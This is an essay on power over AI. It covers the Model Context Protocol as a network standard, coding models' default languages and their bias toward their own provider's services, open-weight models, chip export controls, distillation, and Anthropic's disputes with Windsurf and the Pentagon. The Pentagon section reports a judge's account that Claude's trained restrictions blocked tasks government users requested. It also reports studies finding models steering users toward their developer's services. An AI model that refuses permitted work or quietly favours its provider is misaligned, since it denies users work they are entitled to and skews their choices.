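AI agents need access to outside tools, such as a calendar to arrange meetings or a company's records to answer customers' questions. The Model Context Protocol is a shared method for connecting AI applications to such tools. The owner of a tool publishes a list, in a fixed format, of what the tool can do, and any application that follows the protocol can read the list and ask the tool to act. Each application and each tool needs only one connector, so ten applications and fifty tools need 60, whereas connecting each pair separately could require 500.

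Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol for free use in November 2024. At first Anthropic could change its rules at will, but hardly anyone depended on them. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google announced its support in April. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the Linux Foundation, a body that oversees widely used free software. The protocol's existing maintainers, some of them Anthropic engineers, continued to make the technical decisions.

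In *Network Power* (2008), the legal and political theorist David Singh Grewal offers an explanation for why OpenAI would adopt a competitor's standard. Each new user makes a shared standard more attractive to everyone else. The first users choose it on its merits, but later ones increasingly choose it because of who else is using it. Past a certain point, the alternatives have so few users that anyone who refuses the standard is cut off. Nobody has forced the last person to join, and that person may think the standard is bad. Grewal argues that a choice can be voluntary even when there is no acceptable alternative, and that we should count the pressure to join as a form of power.

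A company that makes scheduling software would have lost very little by ignoring the protocol in December 2024. Once the leading AI applications all look for tools through the protocol, the company has the same legal freedom to ignore it, but if it does, agents book meetings with a rival's software.

How much pressure a standard exerts also depends on its design, which Grewal assesses by how easily newcomers can adopt it, whether they can use other standards alongside it, and how open it is to revision. The Model Context Protocol does well on all three. The scheduling company can support it and keep its older connectors, whereas a kettle maker can't use two shapes of plug in the same way. Leaving the protocol would be fairly easy as long as the company had another route to customers.

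Anthropic gave up some of its power over the protocol just as the protocol came to matter more. On the repaired measure, Anthropic's power over each tool maker would fall, because Anthropic can no longer rewrite the rules alone. But the difference between a tool maker's options with and without the protocol would grow. In Guzzini's terms, part of Anthropic's power became governance.

A formal standards process can give a voluntary document legal force. The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details in committees that companies' experts can join. Companies don't have to follow the resulting standards, but once the Commission has accepted them, the law presumes that a company following them meets the requirements they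 cover. A company that uses its own method has to prove that it meets those requirements. A small firm without a legal department will usually find it cheaper to follow the official standard, even if it disagrees with the contents.

The committees missed their original deadline of April 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Common Wealth counts the postponement as a victory for the American government and technology companies, which had put pressure on the Commission. Both explanations may be right. When a law relies on a standard, whoever writes the standard has some power over when the law takes effect. Segal points out that AI companies could also set their own technical and safety standards, which might pre-empt or limit government regulation.

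### What coding models choose when nobody tells them

An AI system could also help set a framework through the choices it makes for its users. If someone asks a coding model for an app without naming a programming language, the model has to pick one. Programmers have always made such choices out of habit, but a single model may make the same choice for millions of people.

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, now old, to start five projects each, such as a fast trading platform, for which Python is usually a poor choice because it runs slowly. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety. When the models were asked which language would be best, their top recommendation matched the language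 they mostly used in only 7 of the 40 cases. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) describes the same fallback to Python but does not treat it as a fault, since a model must choose some language. On that view, the important question is whether a user can change the default.

Libraries, the packages of ready-made code that programmers reuse, showed a similar pattern. The eight models came from six companies, yet all used the same three libraries most often. Twist and colleagues found one of them, pandas, in 58 per cent of tasks. None of the models used Polars, a newer library with similar functions that was gaining followers twice as fast.

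Twist and colleagues suspect that developers favour Python when they select training data or adjust the finished model. A developer could do that to make the model better at programming, without intending to spread Python. And since models from competing companies default to the same choices, no single company's policy can explain them. The shared default looks more like one of Guzzini's ownerless effects than a deliberate choice. It may also reinforce itself. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that AI assistants succeed more often with popular languages and frameworks than with niche ones. That gives programmers another reason to choose the popular ones, which produces more examples for training the next models.

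Other defaults do differ by company. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 kinds of programming task that needed an outside service, such as file storage or translation, that several large providers offered. They tested ten models with ties to one of those providers and three without. If a Google model chose Google's service 50 per cent of the time and the three unconnected models chose it 35 per cent of the time on average, the Google model's bias would be 15 percentage points. This comparison allows for the fact that Google's service may be the most popular.

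Six of the ten models significantly favoured their own provider when they wrote a single piece of code. The largest bias was 18.8 points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias usually grew when models worked as agents to build a ten-file project, reaching 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce the bias.

Early choices also tended to last. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up 90 per cent of its choices in four later files whose tasks did not depend on that decision. To test whether the first file influenced later ones, Catal and colleagues gave three models a first file that already used a particular provider. The later files mostly used the same provider, especially when it was the model's own. A developer who never checked the first choice could end up with a project that is expensive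 to move to another provider.

Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of intent, and they did not measure whether anyone became locked in. Applied here, Abizadeh's question is whether Google could train Gemini to choose evenly among providers if it wanted to. It probably could, at least in part. If so, Google has power over these defaults whether or not it ever meant to use them, while no single company has that power over the general preference for Python.

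At least one newer model is more likely than an older one to write a feature itself instead of using an outside supplier's product. Amplifying, a research firm that sells this kind of testing to software vendors, ran 810 requests through Anthropic's coding agent for *What Fable Actually Chooses*. The model, Claude Fable 5, picked the payment company Stripe in all 21 of its identifiable choices about payments. But it wrote the feature itself in 21 per cent of all its choices, compared with 11 per cent for a model two generations older. When asked to add a cache, which stores frequently used data for quick access, Fable wrote its own more than half the time, while the older model never did. If models can write a replacement for a supplier's product in minutes, that supplier has less power over its customers, although the customers may come to rely more on the model.

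We also can't infer that a default is bad just because it is strong. Ong and Vikati (2026) acknowledge in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, an earlier edition of the same research, that a model may nearly always pick a tool because the tool is better than its rivals, or just because it appears more often in the training data.

The best evidence against a large effect comes from work on real projects. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to existing software. Only 1.3 per cent added a new library, and the agents used a wide range of libraries overall. In an established project, someone has already chosen the language and most of the tools, so agents' defaults matter most when a project begins. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that coding agents were spreading fast on GitHub, the main site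 where programmers share code, so agents may soon start many more projects. Nobody has yet shown that agents' preferences have changed which tools programmers use worldwide.

### The alternative of a free download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a hospital, for example, has a copy on its own computers, the developer cannot raise the price or withdraw it. Open-weight models are therefore the most promising way for customers of a paid model to stop depending on its developer.

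Open-weight models are good enough to make the threat of leaving credible. Späth notes that they have repeatedly closed the gap to the best models within months. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter. People can also adapt them. Rohozinski mentions a version of the Chinese model Qwen that researchers in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages without needing approval from any American company.

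Using a model with a given level of ability is also getting much cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs 1,000 dollars would cost about 77 dollars a year later. A company that controls access to this year's abilities will not be able to charge much for them next year.

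Whether a few months' delay matters depends on the user. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' notes could move to a slightly older model and hardly notice. A bank defending its network against attackers who have the newest models may not be able to wait. On the repaired measure, a good open-weight model raises the hospital's score in the worst case, so the paid provider has little power over the hospital, but the provider's power over the bank falls much less.

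People who download an open-weight model still need chips to run it. Many rent computers for this, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer DeepSeek's models on their clouds. These users depend less on the company that trained the model, but just as much on whoever owns the data centre. DeepSeek or Moonshot could also keep its next model private, and the copies already downloaded would slowly fall behind. Späth expects the outcome to depend on whether leading companies can stop others from reproducing their models at lower cost.

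### Do firms govern, or states, or both?

Several scholars have applied Strange's ideas to AI, and they disagree about where its power comes from. Ereli proposes compute as a fifth structure or, more precisely, as the material base on which the other four increasingly depend. Armies, factories, banks and universities use AI, so whoever controls compute influences them all.

Strange would probably have objected to the idea of a base, as she did to Cox's layer cake. Compute depends on the other structures too. Private investors put more than 109 billion dollars into American AI in 2024, and far fewer data centres would have been built without that money. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, starts with finance for this reason. In his scheme, finance pays for infrastructure, which makes AI capability possible, and that capability may raise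 productivity. Expectations of higher productivity then attract more finance. If investors stopped expecting those gains, building would slow down however many chips Nvidia could supply. Herrera's circle is closer to Strange's pyramid, though it is conceptual and he does not test it with data.

A second disagreement is about who holds this power. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, thinks AI is moving economic and increasingly political power from governments to companies. The field began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. Most governments have been reluctant to regulate for fear of driving innovation abroad, and when they take technology companies to court, their lawyers are outmatched. Chesterman compares the companies' power to that of the East India Company,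 which once controlled half of world trade and had its own army.

The figures on who builds models show who produces AI, but not whether companies or governments would win a dispute. A government that chooses not to regulate can later decide to do so. Chesterman acknowledges in a footnote that some authoritarian governments use AI companies to strengthen their own power. Segal sees little question that in China the Communist Party is in command.

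In *Between retreat and return*, Bosoer rereads *The Retreat of the State* thirty years on and accepts that the largest technology companies have structural power. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, as it might to a foreign country. But Bosoer sees no sign that the state is retreating. Governments around the world have started projects to reduce their dependence on these companies. The United States is one of the few that is not trying to, arguably because most of the companies are American. These projects are good evidence that states still want control, but weaker evidence that they can get it, since most are new and many use American chips.

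Common Wealth argues that the American government and the largest technology companies govern together, as allies that also compete for advantage. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the national commission that advised the government on AI, and executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon sat on it. More recently, the government bought a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and demanded a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from selling certain chips in China. Common Wealth expects the companies to gain the advantage as more public services run on their clouds.

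This account fits the American evidence best, but it is hard to refute because it can explain cooperation between the government and a company as alliance, and conflict as rivalry within that alliance. To be testable, it would have to predict which side gives way on which subjects. One possible prediction, based on the figures on concentration, is that governments will prevail on chips and minerals, where they can stop goods at a border, and companies will prevail on the design of models and their default settings, which officials understand less well.

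A Danish ministry that rents an American model on an American cloud can change neither the company nor the US government, so it may matter little to the ministry which of them sets the terms. It does matter when the two disagree and the ministry has to work out which of them can switch off the service.

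## What happened when access to AI was restricted or its terms changed

Since 2022, governments and companies have repeatedly cut off access to AI or changed the terms on which others could use it. These cases are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each: who changed whose choices, whether they meant to, how soon those affected found a substitute, and whether counting people's options before and after would have shown the change.

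Giving an order to one party is relational power in Strange's sense, while changing the terms that everyone faces is closer to structural power. A government may have to give orders to a few companies before it can change the terms for everyone else.

### Chips that China could not buy, then could not rent

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia had to obey this order, which also changed what the market offered to Chinese developers who had no dealings with Washington. Akimitsu argues that governments use export controls at this end of the supply chain because competition law cannot reach foreign or state-controlled suppliers.

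Washington has revised the controls several times, and Chinese developers have usually had something to fall back on.

| Date | What Washington did | What Chinese developers could turn to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with one another | Nvidia's A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly |
| October 2023 | Extended the requirement to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip |
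| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Chips they already had, Chinese chips and chips rented abroad |
| August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 for 15 per cent of the revenue | The H20 |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved customers for a quarter of the revenue | The H200, if both governments allowed it |
| November 2026 | Required licences for renting out restricted chips in bulk to Chinese companies | Chinese chips and whatever had already reached China |

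Nvidia was selling the A800 about a month after the first rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which competed with leading American models, on 2,048 H800s. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The controls did not stop Chinese developers from competing, but nobody knows what they would have built with all the chips they wanted.

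Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that they could legally use a restricted Nvidia chip as long as it stayed in another country. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department acted against this on 16 November 2026 with a rule on data centres abroad. The rule, which took effect three days later, also requires licences for chips going to five more countries. Companies that rent out restricted chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end the access.

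AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of the delayed business may come back once licences arrive. But the figure suggests that the rule quickly affected people it was not aimed at, since the owners of those data centres and their server suppliers lost customers too. Washington must have foreseen this, so it is more like the Bundesbank's effect on Italy than an accident.

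SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, have reached China anyway. A licence rule takes an option away only from people whom the government can keep from getting the chips. Members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled an inquiry into chips diverted through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

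It is too early to say how well Chinese developers will replace what they rented. SemiAnalysis thinks they may train models in China and run the finished ones abroad. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who expect a faster shift to domestic chips. Tao was writing in the Global Times, a state newspaper with good reason to play down the damage, but concedes that training the most advanced models will be harder and cites a CNBC report that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen through 2027.

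An option measure would register the November rule, but it might not show who had the power beforehand. Suppose a Chinese laboratory can train a model of any of four sizes with rented chips, but only the two smallest with chips at home. If each size counts as one goal and success is certain, the laboratory's score falls from 2 bits to 1 when it loses the rented chips. In October it would have scored 2 bits, the same as a Brazilian laboratory renting from the same data centre, even though Washington already had the power to reduce the Chinese laboratory's score to 1. The repaired measure would have shown that power.

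The score would also start to fall before the February deadline, because a laboratory that can rent chips only until 17 February cannot sensibly start a training run in January that will last until April. The measure has to include access over the next several months to register this loss.

The Commerce Department issued the rule while President Trump was preparing for talks with China's leader, Xi Jinping (Outlook India, *US-China AI Chip War*, 2026). If Washington offered to relax the rule in return for a concession from Beijing, it would be using control over a framework to strike a particular bargain, as it did when it threatened SWIFT over Iran.

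### Learning from a rival's answers

Chips are unusually easy to control because, as Sastry and colleagues (2024, cited by Akimitsu) point out, they can be detected, counted and withheld, and very few companies make them. None of this is true of a model's abilities. A company that sells a model's answers gives every customer a little of the model's ability, and a customer who collects enough answers can use them to train another model, a process called distillation.

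OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing models by distilling theirs. In *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing so anyway: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale and to the breach of the American companies' terms.

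China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless the next day. Its spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that the advisory was evidence of Washington's "technological hegemony" (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation. It was objecting to one country deciding which methods of training AI models count as theft, an ability Strange would have called structural power.

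If the agencies are right, six companies ignored the terms for most of two years and used what they learned, so that ability was worth little in this case. The same clause has much more effect on a start-up in Ohio, which signs the contract in its own name and can expect a lawsuit if it breaks it. Strange thought that power over knowledge often consists in excluding others, but the American companies could not enforce their exclusion against everyone. They taught their rivals unintentionally, as a side effect of selling answers.

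The agencies also say that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, not just a supplement to it. If so, these companies depend heavily on American models, and an American company that found a way to shut them out would gain a lot of power over them. The evidence is thin. In a November 2026 Reuters report, one unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, the size of the gap a year later will be better evidence than any of these opinions.

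Counting the options available just before and after the advisory would show almost no difference, because the agencies recommended precautions but banned nothing. The larger problem is deciding what to count, since a researcher who treated the terms of use as the limits of what is possible would conclude that Chinese developers could not train on American models' answers at all. Goal-attainment power would be a better measure here, because it depends on what people can achieve, whether or not someone has forbidden it.

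### A supplier that withdrew its model

A company can refuse to serve one customer without changing its terms for anyone else. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf made a coding program that let software developers choose which AI model helped them, and Claude was a popular choice. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice.

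The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. Anthropic acted on purpose, but the case is hard to call relational power because Anthropic did not ask Windsurf to do anything.

Windsurf found substitutes at once, though they were worse. It bought some access to Claude from other companies that hosted it, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through. Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Claude became available in Windsurf again.

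Whether an option measure would show the withdrawal depends on whose options we count. A programmer with an Anthropic account could use Claude in Windsurf much as before, but Windsurf itself could no longer reliably sell the model that many of its customers wanted. A count for the whole market would hardly have changed, because dozens of other products still offered Claude. But every company behind those products had now seen what might happen if a competitor of Anthropic's tried to buy it, and some may have taken care to support a second model even though their own contracts had not changed.

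### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's

Anthropic was on the other side of a much larger dispute in 2026, with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For the military's version of Claude, these two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see or stop what the department did with the model.

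The department began on 9 January 2026, when its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. When a buyer that large adopts a standard clause, it sets a framework for its suppliers. Anthropic had been negotiating over similar language since the previous autumn. It agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the department or its partners. He warned that the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, under which it could declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

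Anthropic refused the clause Hegseth wanted. Sweden, given a similar choice by Ribbentrop, had granted Germany the use of its railways. The US government could not make Anthropic agree, though it could do the company a great deal of harm. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

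The government and Anthropic could manage without each other, but neither found it easy. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". Several agencies blocked Claude the same day or within a week, and one of Anthropic's partners moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. The military was slower to leave, and the department gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems. In April, after a court had suspended the ban, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly started using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

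Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The department was free to choose another supplier, as any customer is, but Lin found that the government had used its sovereign power, not the power of a party to a contract, when it tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. She also noted that a senior official wrote to Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, even though the designation treated the company as a suspected saboteur.

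On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Anthropic had argued that the law was meant for hostile actors. The majority, as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), replied that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Guzzini had similarly defined power by its effects and left out intention.

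The judges also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the military has it. Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and that these had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. Lin attributed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer may be unable to interfere with a model in use but have already determined much of its behavior through training. A measure of control based only on who can switch a model off would miss the effect of that training.

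**Effect on other suppliers.** The third judge, Karen Henderson, warned in her dissent that under this reading a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is able and willing to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint. If they are right, an order against one company has changed the terms for all suppliers, though the change may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

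Contractors' loss of options depended on whose account of the restriction they believed. Hegseth's announcement seemed to forbid them to use Claude for anything. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use it for work unrelated to the department. A shipbuilder could therefore keep using Claude in its payroll office under the lawyers' reading, but not under the apparent meaning of Hegseth's announcement. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers wrote to ask how they were affected. Empowerment falls when an agent does not know what its actions will lead to, so a measure of empowerment might capture this confusion, whereas a list of what the law allowed would not.

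### Models and findings that stayed inside the companies

In the cases so far, somebody lost something they had been using or were about to use. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved. No customer lost a model, so counting customers' options on 29 November and 1 December would give the same result, even though Anthropic had decided what they could have. To see the effect, we have to compare the actual December with one in which Anthropic released a new model.

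Customers who want a more capable model can also wait for a competitor to release one. Amodei also delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. If that is roughly right, a single company that holds back has very little power over what the field can do, though it has a lot over what its own customers can use.

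The withheld discoveries about encryption had wider effects. Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by making them unreadable to anyone without the key. In early December US officials urged organisations to move faster to new kinds of encryption. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times traced this warning to unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic. A bank's security staff now had a reason to replace systems years earlier than planned, but they had to take it on trust because they did not know what the two companies had found. This fits Strange's view that power over knowledge depends on other people believing in it.

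It is less clear who had power over the companies. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The agency has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

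Even if the NSA did make the request, we can't tell whether it changed anything. Sweden had refused German troops for a month before it gave in, so we know what it wanted to do. We have no comparable record for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had their own reasons to keep quiet about a way to break codes and might have restricted access without being asked. Even if the agency made no threat, they would also have had to consider what it could do if they refused, especially after what had happened to Anthropic in February.

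Withholding a finding of this kind protects some people's options by limiting other people's. If the companies published it, criminals could do more and everyone with a bank account would be less safe. Secrecy would appear as a loss in a measure of options that covered only researchers, but as a gain, at least for now, in one that covered bank customers. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned in December that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another laboratory finds the same weakness, the two companies' silence will no longer protect anyone.

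### Disputes that never happened

Dated events make it easier to compare people's options before and after, but other things change in the meantime. Between 2022 and 2026, while the US government was revising its export controls, Chinese engineers became more skilled, Chinese chips improved and training methods got cheaper. We can't attribute everything that happened to Chinese AI in that period to the controls. With Windsurf the interval was six weeks, so the cause is much clearer, but we can learn little from one small company's experience about how a hospital or a ministry would cope.

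The cases we know about are also a biased sample, because disputes usually become public only when both sides can withstand them. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon partly because it had many other customers, just as HSBC could refuse the British government. A company that earned most of its money from defence contracts would probably have signed. If we judged the Pentagon's power only from its dispute with Anthropic, we would underestimate its power over suppliers that depend on it.

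Hegseth said in February that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some may have had no objection to the clause and lost nothing by accepting it. Others may have disliked it but decided that fighting it would do them too much harm, in which case the Pentagon had power over them without having to threaten them. Both groups would have signed the same contract, and there would be no court record showing which companies had objected.
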